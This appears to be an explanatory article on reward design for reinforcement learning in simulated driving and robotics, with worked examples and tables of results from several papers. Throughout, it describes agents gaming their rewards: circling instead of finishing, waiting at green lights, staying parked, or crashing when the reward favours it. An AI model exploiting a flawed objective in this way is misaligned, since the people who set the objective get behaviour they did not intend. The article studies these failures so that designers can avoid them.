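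Forbes and colleagues found a similar problem in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are very rare. Agents learning the game often receive an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. They tested three existing methods that stop such a reward from changing the optimal policy, and none of the resulting agents did better than one that received the unmodified reward. One of these methods lets the agent collect the extra reward during an episode, then subtracts the total on the last step.

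### Straight lines and shortest paths

For navigation, the obvious potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal. Suppose the goal is 5 m away, directly behind a fence, and the only gap is 20 m along the fence. When the car reaches the gap, its straight-line distance to the goal is 20.6 m. Leaving discounting aside, it has lost 15.6 in bonuses, which it only gets back after going through the gap. A car that has never been through the gap has not learned that it will get them back, so it may stay at the fence. If the potential is instead minus the length of the shortest drivable path, the car earns a bonus for every metre it drives towards the gap. Both potentials leave the optimal policy unchanged, but only the second guides the car towards it.

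*Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) studied this problem in continuous mazes. According to Khabibullaev and Dandekar, a reward based on distance to the goal led the agents into local optima, even though the best overall policy was unchanged. The agents received most of this reward at the end of an episode, as the negative of the remaining distance, so the experiment did not test the exact form of the progress bonus.

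Khabibullaev and Dandekar also cite a 2026 drone experiment, which didn't use the exact form either. At the highest speed, 9 m/s, drones rewarded for straight-line progress never succeeded, while those rewarded for progress along the shortest path succeeded 44 per cent of the time.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar changed only the reward between conditions. They used two tasks on a 9 × 9 grid, with the start and goal in opposite corners. In one task, a wall with a single opening crosses the grid. In the other, a line of lava replaces the wall, and stepping into it ends the episode. The agent saw only the 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 squares around it and had no memory. It earned between 0.1 and 1 for reaching the goal, depending on how quickly it got there. They trained each agent with PPO for 3 million steps, repeated each condition ten times, and registered their main comparisons in advance.

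They also tested a bonus that rewarded straight-line progress toward the goal but had no penalty for moving away. The table shows the share of test episodes in which the agent reached the goal, averaged over training.

| Task and view | No bonus | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Progress bonus with nothing subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
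| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | not tested |
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | not tested |

The shortest-path potential helped in the lava task, where agents without a bonus mostly failed because they could not find the opening. The evidence that it helped is clear with the smaller view (p = 0.007) but borderline with the larger one (p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential did not help in either task, and in the wall task with the smaller view it was worse than no bonus (p = 0.002).

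Twenty agents were trained with the bonus that subtracted nothing, and none of them learned either task. Under that bonus, moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares gave a discounted return of about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal.

Because the potential was set to zero at the end of an episode, any step into the lava brought a positive bonus, and agents with a bonus in the exact form died more often early in training. With the larger view, 23 per cent of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava when there was no bonus, compared with 29 per cent for the shortest-path potential and 53 per cent for the straight-line one. With the smaller view, the figures were 19, 43 and 58 per cent. In a simulator these deaths only waste time, but a robot learning in the real world would actually crash.

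The low score of 0.65 in the wall task comes from three of the ten agents, which went round in loops and never learned. Their total undiscounted reward was higher when they ran out of time (2.51 to 2.77) than when they reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected the per-step term, which gives an agent a small reward for standing still far from the goal. They shifted the potential so that an agent lost reward for standing still, but two of ten new agents failed anyway, and the cause remains unknown.

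Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, argue that an inaccurate potential reduces the gain in learning speed but does not risk a worse policy. That is true of the optimal policy, but it may not hold for the policy an agent has learned by the time a limited training budget runs out. The three looping agents had an accurate potential and were still failing after 3 million steps.

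These are small grids with a few possible actions, so they are indirect evidence about cars and boats. The shortest-path potential also required a complete map during training, which a simulator can supply but a robot in an unfamiliar building may not have.

### A running robot

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier continuous-control experiment. The researchers trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds, using a PPO policy to control the ten joints in its legs. The base reward covered speed, turning rate, smoothness and effort. They added three shaping rewards, for staying upright, keeping the body at a set height and using the legs symmetrically. They did ten training runs with the base reward alone, ten with the shaping rewards added as ordinary rewards at every step, and ten with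 them added as changes in potential.

The potential-based version learned only slightly faster and reached a slightly higher base return than the others. Its results were more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.95, compared with 1.9 for ordinary shaping and 2.0 for no shaping. Jeon and colleagues also report that its weights were easier to tune, because changing their size made less difference. With ordinary shaping, the robot seemed to prioritise the shaping rewards, at some cost to its actual task.

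Jeon and colleagues left the discount out of the bonus because including it made training unstable, and they acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee. With their discount factor of 0.99, the robot in effect received 1 per cent of each potential as an ordinary reward at every step. The missing discount makes one of their findings hard to interpret. Robots trained on the base reward alone ran with their legs turned inward, and both kinds of shaping corrected this. An exact potential-based bonus could have corrected it only by helping the robot find a gait that scored at least as high under the base reward. Without the discount, the bonus may also have changed which gait was best.

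### When the base reward is wrong

By the theorem, the policy that scores highest under the base reward still scores highest after the bonus is added, even if it is a bad policy. Under the undiscounted speed reward, for example, circling earned 1,200 and driving to the goal earned 200. A potential-based bonus for approaching the goal adds 200 to both if the potential is zero when the episode ends, so circling still earns 1,000 more. For the same reason, a potential for progress round the course would not have made finishing the race the higher-scoring policy for the boat in CoastRunners.

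A harmless bonus cannot supply a missing goal either. The formula for the 200 m road has no separate reward for arriving. If the designer treats progress as guidance and rewrites it in the exact form, the base reward consists only of penalties, and standing still on the centre line scores the same as perfect driving. With discounting and a long time limit, the bonus adds almost exactly 200 to both, so the car gains nothing by setting off. The plain progress term got the car to drive because it changed which policy was best. Müller and Kudenko (2025) likewise note that in tasks with a goal, the incentive to finish there has to come from the original reward. If the designer adds a reward for arriving, driving becomes the better choice, and the bonus can help the car learn to drive.

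## Why do collision penalties produce reckless driving or no driving?

On the 200 m road, a car that crashes halfway scores 50, while one that stays parked on the centre line scores 0. The formula gives a certain crash a higher return than not setting out, the opposite of what the designer wants, because the penalty is too small for the length of the road. A crash scores lower than parking only if it happens in the first 50 m. On a 1 km road, a crash halfway would score 450.

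Increasing the collision penalty enough to rule out dangerous driving can also stop the car from learning to drive at all.

### Crashing compared with staying parked

Knox and colleagues made the same comparison for the ten driving rewards they reconstructed. A collision appears to be impossible in one task. For the other nine, they estimated the undiscounted returns of a successful trip, a trip that goes well until a crash halfway, and a trip on which the car never moves.

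| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban driving, original CARLA reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Urban driving, following turn commands | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Urban driving, with a set target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Urban driving, with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Roundabout in CARLA | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway driving | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
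| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

Seven of the nine rewards give the crash a higher return than staying parked. The exceptions are the intersection and the crowd. (The crash return for the crowd comes from applying the reward formula to Knox and colleagues' assumptions about speed and distance.)

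Under the original CARLA reward, as Knox and colleagues reconstruct it, the car earns 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed it gains. It loses 2 if it ends up entirely in the wrong lane, but only 0.00002 for a collision that wrecks it. On an assumed 1 km trip at 60 km/h, a car that crashes halfway, entirely in the wrong lane, scores 500 + 3 − 2 = 501 after rounding.

Discounting does not change the result on the 200 m road. With γ = 0.99, a drive that ends in a crash halfway has a discounted return of about 45, and parking still has a return of 0.

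Success has the highest return in every row of the table, so despite this ordering, a car does best to avoid a collision if it can do so without lowering its return from success. The size of the penalty matters when caution lowers that return. Suppose the car has stopped at a junction halfway along the 200 m road. It can cross at once and risk an immediate crash, or wait 10 seconds and cross safely. With γ = 0.99, and ignoring acceleration time, the return from completing the remaining 100 m is 63.4 if the car goes now and 23.2 if it waits. With a collision penalty of 50, going now has the higher expected return whenever the risk of a crash is below 35 per cent. With γ = 0.997, the threshold is 16 per cent. To lower the threshold to one in 10,000 with γ = 0.99, the designer would need a penalty of about 400,000.

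### How much risk a reward function tolerates

A reward function can rank the crash below parking and still tolerate a great deal of risk. Knox and colleagues measure this tolerance with the indifference point, the crash rate at which a reward function values driving and staying parked equally. Let p be the share of trips that succeed, and suppose that all the others end in a crash halfway. The indifference point is the value of p that solves

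return when parked = p × return for success + (1 − p) × return for a crash

In the intersection task, the car loses 0.01 per step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and earns 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and that a parked car runs out of time after 20. The returns are then −10.1 for a crash, −1 for parking and 0.8 for success, so

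p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

At this point the car makes about five successful crossings for each crash. A crossing is about 20 m long, and the failed one counts as half, so the car drives about 0.11 km per collision. Any car that drives farther than that between crashes scores better than a parked one.

The reward designed for driving through crowds is the strictest of the nine. It penalises a collision by 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the car's speed in metres per second, and its indifference point is a success rate of 0.962, or 1.02 km per collision. Seven of the rewards have no indifference point, because under them even a car that crashed on every trip would score better than a parked one.

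For comparison, Knox and colleagues used police-reported crashes in the United States to estimate how far human drivers travel between collisions. For a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, they applied a 37-fold increase in risk, and such a driver would travel roughly 2,000 km per collision. Under the crowd reward, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as this teenager and still score as well as a parked car.

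The comparison is rough because police records omit many minor bumps that a simulator counts, and 20 m of intersection is more dangerous than 20 m of ordinary road. The distance per collision is also proportional to the assumed length of the trip. But these problems seem unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000. Knox and colleagues exempt the racing game from the comparison because real-world safety standards do not apply to it.

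However, a lenient indifference point does not make frequent crashes inevitable. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives simulated drivers 1 for reaching their goal and −0.75 for a collision. If a collision does not end the episode, a driver that hits something and then reaches its goal scores 0.25, compared with 0 for staying put. After training, 99.81 per cent of drivers still reached their goals in unfamiliar traffic scenes, and 0.44 per cent collided. The scenes lasted nine seconds, though, and the paper puts the crash rate at about one every 30 minutes, far worse than that of human drivers. The indifference point indicates how badly a car can drive before parking scores higher, but how well the car drives after training also depends on how hard crashes are to avoid.

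### The penalty for one crash in N trips

Suppose the designer of the 200 m road decides that the car should drive only if it crashes on fewer than one trip in N. In N trips at exactly this rate, the car makes N − 1 clean drives worth 200 each and has one crash halfway, worth 100 minus the penalty C. Driving ties with parking when these add up to zero:

200 × (N − 1) + 100 − C = 0, so C = 200 × (N − ½)

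| Crash rate | Penalty at which driving ties with parking |
|---|---|
| Every trip | 100 |
| 1 trip in 2 | 300 |
| 1 trip in 10 | 1,900 |
| 1 trip in 100 | 19,900 |
| 1 trip in 10,000 | 1,999,900 |

For one crash in 10,000 trips, the penalty is about 2 million, which is 40,000 times the 50 in the formula. Discounting with γ = 0.99 raises the penalty to about 2.3 million.

Because progress earns 1 per metre, the penalty equals the number of metres driven per collision at the indifference point. A penalty of 2 million therefore corresponds to 2,000 km per collision, which is close to Knox and colleagues' figure for a drunk teenage driver. A designer would need a much larger penalty to make the car match a sober driver.

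Choosing N means judging how much harm a trip is worth. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of the reward in money, and note that the US Department of Transportation already does this for a statistical life, which it valued at $11.6 million in 2020. If a passenger would pay one dollar for the 200 m ride, a dollar corresponds to 200 units of reward, and the penalty for a death would be about 2.3 billion units.

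*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that a fixed penalty is the same for a minor bump at low speed as for hitting pedestrians at high speed. Some designers therefore make the penalty grow with the damage or the speed of impact. Under the crowd reward, the penalty for hitting someone is 1,500 at 1 m/s and 100,500 at 10 m/s. This gives the car an incentive to slow down when it cannot avoid a collision, but it still has an incentive to park, because driving still risks a penalty that parking avoids.

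### Why a learner parks

A large collision penalty suits a car that already drives well, but every car starts out driving badly. If a half-trained car crashes on one trip in 100 and the penalty is 2 million, its average return is about −19,800 per trip. A parked car gets 0, so any policy change that makes the car move less raises its return. Knox and colleagues describe such a car as correctly learning that it is not yet safe enough to drive. Once it parks, it stops gathering the experience that would make it safer. Parking is then a local optimum, even though driving with fewer than one crash in 10,000 trips would score higher.

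*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* explains how PPO can produce drivers that freeze on the road when a collision reduces reward but does not end the episode. PPO estimates future reward and makes an action less likely when its outcome falls short of the estimate. At first the drivers act almost randomly and hit road edges far more often than they reach goals, so most of the feedback is negative and discourages actions such as accelerating. The paper recommends making sure that the drivers also reach some goals early in training, which requires enough randomness in their actions. It offers this explanation as advice to other researchers and reports no experiment to test it.

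Penalties for other mistakes can also produce a car that doesn't drive. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) warns that too large a penalty for leaving the lane makes the car wait for the episode to end. Its reward subtracts 0.1 at every step to keep the car moving, but the speed term is worth 8 per step at 8 m/s, so it provides most of the incentive to move. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) uses only penalties, including one for deviating from the desired speed, and notes that the car may not move if this penalty has too little weight.

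Designers have found ways around the problem. *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives its speed reward a separate weight while the car accelerates from a standstill. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) rewards a simulated car for speed, subtracts 100 for each collision and sets a minimum speed above zero. The minimum speed keeps the car from standing still, but it would not work on a road where the car sometimes has to stop.

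### Cars that hardly moved

*VLM-RL* (2024) reports several cars that learned to barely move. It proposes a reward based on a model that matches images with text, and compares it in CARLA with rewards from earlier work. The table shows four of the comparison runs, each averaged over three repetitions of 1 million steps. TIRL-SAC, ASAP-RL-PPO and LORD are earlier methods, and SAC (soft actor-critic) is a training algorithm like PPO.

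| Reward | Speed in training (km/h) | Distance per training episode (m) | Training episodes with a collision | Speed in testing (km/h) | Success in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only (TIRL-SAC) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.3% | 0.37 | 0% |
| Progress, arrival and overtaking, minus collisions (ASAP-RL-PPO) | 2.86 | 3.99 | 21% | 1.25 | 0% |
| Penalty for scenes that resemble a collision (LORD) | 0.08 | 4.94 | 9.5% | 0.17 | 0% |
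| The same penalty plus a speed reward (LORD-Speed) | 18.1 | 817 | 92% | 18.9 | 67% |

The TIRL-SAC car received −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and it learned to stay parked. No policy can score above 0 with this reward, so parking scores as well as perfect driving. *VLM-RL* calls the parking a local optimum, but it is a global optimum, and the fault lies in the reward.

The ASAP-RL-PPO car is a better example of a learner that parks despite an incentive to drive. It earned reward for progress and for arriving, but drove only 28 m on average in testing. *VLM-RL* suggests that the reward may be too conservative. The training algorithm could also explain the result, since the comparison did not vary the collision penalty.

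*VLM-RL* reports its own runs of these methods, so the results are not a fair test of the original systems. The original ASAP-RL, for example, also used demonstrations and ready-made driving skills, which make it easier for a car to get moving. *DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) gives the same average test results for these methods, so its table is not independent confirmation.

In the two LORD runs, changing the reward replaced one fault with the other. The car barely moved with the penalty alone. When a speed reward was added, it drove at 18 km/h and collided in 92 per cent of training episodes. Part of the increase arose because the second car drove about 165 times as far per episode. The nearly stationary car had far more collisions per kilometre, about 2,900 compared with 5.4.

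Wasif and colleagues saw a similar result when they removed a term that multiplies scores for speed, lane position, heading and stability. The car's average speed fell from 19.4 to 0.58 km/h, and it never completed a route successfully. They attribute this to the loss of a safety check, but the term also contained the explicit reward for speed, and losing that seems the more likely reason the car almost stopped.

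Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, encountered both faults while tuning a reward for simulated highway driving. When they rewarded the car for any positive speed, it learned to avoid collisions but drove too cautiously. When they gave a large reward for high speed, it accelerated constantly and soon crashed. They settled on 0.5 per step for accelerating or holding top speed and −1 for a collision, along with a reward for keeping to the right-hand lane.

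### When crashing early costs less than arriving

A designer may try to get a parked car moving by penalising every step. Suppose the only reward terms on the 200 m road are −1 per step and −50 for a collision. The total reward is −200 for arriving, −1,200 for standing still until the time limit, and −51 for crashing on the first step, so the best policy is to crash as soon as possible. For a car already on its way, finishing is better than crashing immediately only when less than 51 m remain.

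A collision penalty above 199 makes a clean drive the best policy. But a learner that weaves about and needs 600 steps to arrive still scores higher by crashing at once unless the penalty is above 599. If the penalty is above 1,199, waiting for the time limit scores higher than crashing at once, so parking is again the better option for a car that cannot yet drive.

The model car that Fernandes and colleagues trained crashed for the same reason. The imbalance is similar in Knox and colleagues' estimates for the car with the separate motion planner. Parking scores −3,711, mainly because the car loses reward at every step for being slower than its desired speed, while a crash halfway scores 175. The collision penalty of 50 would have to be about 3,900 for the crash to score below parking.

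This estimate assumes, as Knox and colleagues state, that the desired speed stays at 60 km/h. In this task, however, the agent sets the desired speed. If it could lower that speed almost to zero before parking, the speed penalty would nearly vanish, but the car would still collect a reward at every step for keeping its distance from other vehicles. Parking would then score about 2,300, compared with 550 for a successful trip, so the same reward could favour parking over everything else. For the other six rewards that rank the crash above parking, the gap is too wide for reasonable changes in the assumptions to reverse the ranking.

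### Penalties that grow during training

Strict collision penalties can stop a car from learning, and some designers might defend lenient ones for this reason. Knox and colleagues acknowledge the problem but object to building leniency into the reward permanently, because whether a penalty is too large depends on how well the car currently drives. As the car improves, a penalty that once allowed it to learn becomes too weak to make it careful.

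They propose setting the final penalty according to the risk people would accept on real roads. The designer would start training with a much smaller penalty and gradually raise it to that level. The lower penalty is a temporary shaping reward, so it doesn't change which policy is best once training reaches the full penalty.

The table of penalties for different crash rates shows how such a schedule could work on the 200 m road. While the car crashes on every second trip, driving scores higher than parking if the penalty is below 300. Once it crashes on one trip in 10, the designer can raise the penalty to almost 1,900, and at one in 100 to almost 19,900. If the penalty rises faster than the car improves, parking can score higher than driving. Knox and colleagues also suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well. A car that crashes on only one trip in 100 at the start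 could skip the early stages of the schedule.

The last stages are the hardest because crashes, the events that matter most, are rare. At one crash in 10,000 trips, the car drives for about 56 hours between crashes. Nearly every trip returns 200, but a trip with a crash returns about −2 million. The standard deviation of the return is therefore about 20,000 per trip, or 100 times the return from a clean trip, which makes it hard to tell whether a small change to the policy has helped.

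Knox and colleagues did not test the schedule. They left it to future work to show that a car can learn from a reward with a realistic tolerance for risk.

### Limiting the crash rate directly

Constrained reinforcement learning takes collisions out of the reward. The designer sets a limit, such as one crash in 10,000 trips, and the algorithm looks for the policy that makes the most progress without exceeding it. Extra progress can no longer compensate for a crash rate above the limit. Parking and careful driving both stay within the limit, but careful driving earns almost 200 per trip, while parking earns 0.

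Many of these algorithms still use a penalty internally. They raise it while the measured crash rate is above the limit and lower it while the rate is below, so the designer does not have to plan a schedule. A car that crashes often may still park when the penalty gets high, but a parked car never crashes, so the penalty falls until driving becomes worthwhile again. With a fixed penalty of 2 million, the car would stay parked. The adjustable penalty may also never need to get that high, because it only has to outweigh what the car gains by taking a risk, such as the ten seconds it saves at the junction.

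The designer still has to choose the limit and decide what counts as a crash. If the limit is per trip, a car that crashes on one trip in 5,000 can meet a limit of one in 10,000 by refusing to set out half the time. A limit per kilometre prevents this. A car can also meet an average limit while still being dangerous at one junction, if most of its other roads are easy. The limit applies to the finished policy, so the car may exceed it many times while it is learning.

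Checking a strict limit takes a lot of driving. To be 95 per cent confident that the car crashes on fewer than one trip in 10,000, the designer needs about 30,000 trips without a crash. On the 200 m road that is 6,000 km, which is easy in a simulator but slow and expensive with a real car.

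## How do lane, speed and comfort terms distort driving?

Unlike a collision, being off centre in a lane is not bad in itself. Designers penalise it mainly because a car that drifts is more likely to hit something or break the law. Staying centred usually helps the car avoid both, but when a parked vehicle blocks the lane it does not, and the car still loses reward for moving over.

### Rewarding the method

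Standard textbooks on artificial intelligence and reinforcement learning say that a reward should measure outcomes, not describe how to achieve them. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 driving papers and are confident that 13 break this rule. Some of these papers penalise a car for changing lanes, not steering straight or having its turn signal on. Others reward it for overtaking or keeping far away from other vehicles. These penalties and rewards are sensible on only some roads.

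A few terms are hard to classify. For example, one paper's reward function includes a term that rewards a car for keeping to the right-hand lane when that lane is free. Only some US states require this by law, so whether the term measures an outcome (obeying the law) depends on where the car drives.

Speed and comfort terms can reward either an outcome or a method. A speed term can reward arriving sooner, which is an outcome, or matching a target speed, which is a method. For comfort, the outcome is the acceleration a passenger feels, and the steering angle is only a stand-in for it. One of the ten rewards that Knox and colleagues reconstructed subtracts half the square of the steering angle. A given angle gets the same penalty whether the car is parking or swerving at speed, although doubling the speed quadruples the sideways acceleration.

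Designers expect reward terms to trade off against each other. A car that brakes hard to avoid a collision loses some comfort, and with sensible weights that is the right choice. But if the car passes too close to a cyclist because it is staying centred in its lane, it sacrifices safety for a lane position nobody wanted.

### Passing a parked car

In an earlier example with w = 1, the car did better to stop behind a parked van than to pass it near the end of the road. To find the weight at which stopping becomes the better choice, suppose a car is parked at the 150 m mark of the 200 m road. To get past, the agent's car has to move 2 m sideways for 30 steps. The lane term costs it 2 × 30 × w = 60w, and the last 50 m of road earn it 50. If it stops behind the parked car on the centre line, it earns nothing more and loses nothing. Passing is therefore better only if

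50 − 60w > 0, so w < 0.83

When w is above a certain limit, the best policy is to stop behind the parked car permanently. That limit depends on details that have little to do with how dangerous it is to pass.

| Situation | Largest w at which passing beats stopping |
|---|---|
| As described | 0.83 |
| Discount factor of 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Time steps of 0.05 s instead of 0.1 s | 0.42 |
| Passing at 5 m/s instead of 10 m/s | 0.42 |
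| Parked car at 170 m instead of 150 m | 0.50 |
| Bonus of 50 for arriving | 1.67 |

Halving the time step or the speed doubles the number of steps the car spends off centre and so halves the limit, although a careful driver would slow down to pass.

Below the limit, the lane term still affects how the car passes. At w = 0.5, passing with a 2 m offset gives a return of 20, and passing with a 2.5 m offset gives 12.5. Suppose the 2 m pass risks an immediate collision, which gives a return of −50, and the 2.5 m pass carries no such risk. The 2 m pass has the higher expected return unless the risk exceeds 7.5/70, or about 11 per cent.

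A designer who wants the lane term only as guidance can define it as the change in a potential function equal to −w times the offset. Ignoring discounting, the car then loses 2w when it moves out and gets 2w back when it returns, so the total reward for passing is 50 whatever the value of w. But weaving also has no net penalty, as long as the car ends up back in the middle. If driving in the oncoming lane is dangerous or illegal, the designer has to penalise it in the base reward.

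### A racing car that keeps to the middle

Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared four rewards in a rally game. The speed is v, the angle between the car's heading and the road is α, the distance from the middle of the road is d, and the width of the road is b:

1. v × cos α
2. v × (cos α − d)
3. v × (cos α − max(d − b/2, 0))
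4. v × (cos α − 1/(1 + e^(−4(d − b/2))))

The first formula, from earlier work, rewards speed along the road. Jaritz and colleagues found that it did not stop the car from sliding along the guard rail, since the rail runs parallel to the road. The second also subtracts the car's distance from the middle of the road. The third subtracts nothing until the car leaves the road, and the fourth is a smooth version of the third. None of them penalises collisions directly.

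In a comparison on one track, the car hit objects 9.2 times per kilometre with the first formula and 2.3 times with the second, while its average speed fell from 106.3 to 91.4 km/h. The third formula comes closest to rewarding the outcome itself, staying on the road, but it performed worst of the three new ones. Jaritz and colleagues suggest that the formula's flat stretch gives the learning algorithm too little guidance. This is the usual argument for rewarding a method, since a term that describes good driving can be easier to learn from than one that only measures the result.

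Multiplying the lane penalty by speed also removes two of the distortions in the table, because the car then loses a fixed amount per metre driven off centre, regardless of its speed or the length of the time steps. It doesn't solve the parked-car problem if d is in metres. The second formula then behaves like w = 1, so the car loses 30 while passing the parked car, earns 20 on the remaining road and would score higher by stopping.

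The trained car did not take bends on the inside as a racing driver would. Jaritz and colleagues explain that the network lacks anticipation, and that "the car will always try to remain in the track center". For example, on a right-angled bend whose centre line has a radius of 20 m, with 2.5 m of usable track on either side, a car that enters wide, touches the inside and leaves wide can follow an arc with a radius of about 35 m. The speed at which tyres lose grip rises with the square root of the radius, so the car could go about 30 per cent faster than on the centre line. But it would be well over 1 m from the middle on average, and the second formula gives a negative reward at that distance.

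Knox and colleagues consider the behaviour a loophole that the reward encourages. Jaritz and colleagues did not test how much of it poor anticipation caused, but under the second formula even a car with perfect anticipation would have stayed near the middle.

### Missing terms and double counting

Two of the ten reconstructed rewards penalise every lane change. In one, the car receives 1 for each 2-second step, minus the fraction by which it misses its desired speed, and loses 0.01 for each lane change. A car stuck behind a lorry at 10 per cent below its desired speed loses 0.1 per step, so the gain from changing lanes quickly outweighs the penalty. But a car already at its desired speed gains nothing by moving over for a stranded motorist, so even a penalty this small is enough to keep it in its lane. Knox and colleagues object to lane-change penalties because moving away from vehicles or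 pedestrians who act unpredictably is good driving.

The other reward adds 0.5 for overtaking a vehicle and subtracts 0.25 for each lane change. A car that pulls out, overtakes and moves back in gets a total of zero from these terms, while one that stays out gets 0.25. The designers presumably wanted fewer needless lane changes, but apart from its effect on speed, the reward also discourages the car from returning to its lane.

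An agent can sacrifice any outcome that its reward leaves out. The formula for the 200 m road has no comfort term, so without discounting, a smooth drive and a violent one both earn 200. With γ = 0.99, the violent drive earns more. Starting from rest, a car that accelerates gently at 1 m/s² to 10 m/s has a discounted return of about 55, compared with 77 for one that accelerates at 4 m/s².

To add a comfort term, a designer must decide what counts as uncomfortable. Jaeger and colleagues had no human data for the cars in CARLA, so they set wide limits, allowing sideways acceleration of up to 9 m/s², close to the acceleration of gravity. In nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded real-world driving, the limit is 4.89 m/s², based on human data. They warn that a policy trained with the wide limits might not be comfortable in a real car.

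A reward can also count the same outcome twice. Knox and colleagues give the example of separate penalties for collisions and repair costs, both of which include damage to the car. One remedy is to exclude repairs from the collision penalty, so that it covers only harm to people and other property.

Counting an outcome twice also weakens every other term relative to it. Suppose the designer of the 200 m road adds a speed reward worth 1 per metre driven. On a straight road this repeats the progress term, so a clean drive now earns 400. The lane and collision terms are unchanged, so they count for half as much relative to progress. The car would now pass the parked car at any w up to 1.67, so even a designer who had chosen w carefully would have to retune it.

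### Waiting at a green light

The dominant reward design for CARLA prescribes the method at every step. Knox and colleagues reconstruct an early version, from a 2020 paper by Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde:

reward = 1 − (speed error)/40 − 0.5 × (distance from path)/2 − 0.5 × (heading error)/10

The speed error is the difference between the car's speed and a desired speed in km/h, the distance is in metres, and the heading error is in degrees. In turns, the reward divides the heading error by 25 instead of 10. A hand-written program works out the path and sets the desired speed according to traffic lights and obstacles. The reward therefore teaches the car to copy that program, so the car can drive only about as well as the program allows.

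On the 200 m road, this reward could leave the car stopped behind the parked car. If the program sets the desired speed to zero behind an obstacle, the stopped car earns the full reward of 1 at every step. Trying to pass ends the episode with a penalty if the car gets more than 2 m from the path.

Roach, the planner whose reward Jaeger and colleagues tested, uses a similar design. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021) reports a driving score of 95 for Roach and 87 for a rule-based autopilot. According to Jaeger and colleagues, the paper's benchmark had no safety-critical scenarios, such as another car running a red light. When they retrained Roach and tested it on routes with 5 to 21 such scenarios each, it scored 22 with its original training settings and 34 with settings developed for Atari games.

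Some of Roach's faults come directly from its hand-written rules. The reward trains it to drive at no more than 6 m/s (about 22 km/h), although other traffic in the test reaches 80 km/h. The path changes lanes at fixed places, and the episode ends if the car gets 3.5 m from the chosen lane. If another car is approaching in the target lane, Roach has to stop and wait, even on a motorway. Jaeger and colleagues often saw it change lanes anyway and crash.

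Early in training, some of the cars also learned to wait at green lights. When a light is red, the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward without any risk. Lights in CARLA often stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car that waits through the green loses only a little reward before it earns the full speed reward again at the next red.

The 2020 formula shows how this can be worthwhile. Suppose the light is red for 30 seconds and green for 5, with a desired speed of 20 km/h on green. A car waiting on the path earns 1 per step during red and 0.5 during green, an average of 0.93. A half-trained car that drives on, but is typically 5 km/h off its desired speed, 20 cm off the path and 2 degrees off its heading, earns about 0.73. Perfect driving earns 1. The half-trained car does better to wait, while a perfect driver does better to go. (Toromanoff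 and colleagues ended the episode if a car stood still with no red light or obstacle ahead, which would have prevented this.)

In many of Jaeger and colleagues' training runs, the car eventually no longer waited at green lights but still approached them unusually slowly. In one case, it slowed from 4 to 3 m/s before a green light and sped up to 5 m/s after passing it. They presume it slowed down to give the light time to turn red.

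### Multiplying instead of adding

To replace this design, Jaeger and colleagues propose a reward called CaRL:

reward = percentage of the route completed in this step × penalty factors − T

Each factor is 1 when the car drives properly and lower when it does not.

| Fault | Factor |
|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Distance from the nearest lane centre | falls from 1 at the centre to 0 on the lane marking |
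| Speeding | falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| On course to hit something within 1 second | 0.5 |
| Exceeding comfort limits | falls from 1 to 0.5 as the car exceeds up to six limits |

The episode ends if the car collides, leaves the road, runs a red light or stop sign, strays more than 30 m from the route or stands still for more than 90 seconds. The penalty T is 1 for a collision or a red light and 0 otherwise. Jaeger and colleagues keep it small so that an untrained car does not learn to avoid driving. A car that crashes halfway along the route still scores about 49, compared with 0 for staying parked.

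The reward for the whole route totals 100, however long the car takes. A car waiting at a green light earns nothing because it makes no progress. Completing the route without faults gives both the highest possible return and the best driving score.

CaRL's reward would get the car past the obstacle on the 200 m road. If the progress reward stays at 1 per metre and the next lane carries oncoming traffic, the factor is 0 for 30 m. The car earns nothing over that distance but earns 20 on the remaining road, while stopping earns 0. If the next lane carries traffic in the same direction, the car is 1.5 m from that lane's centre while passing, so the factor is 0.14 and the total rises to about 24. Shorter time steps or slower driving do not change these figures, and the reward has no w that could be set too high.

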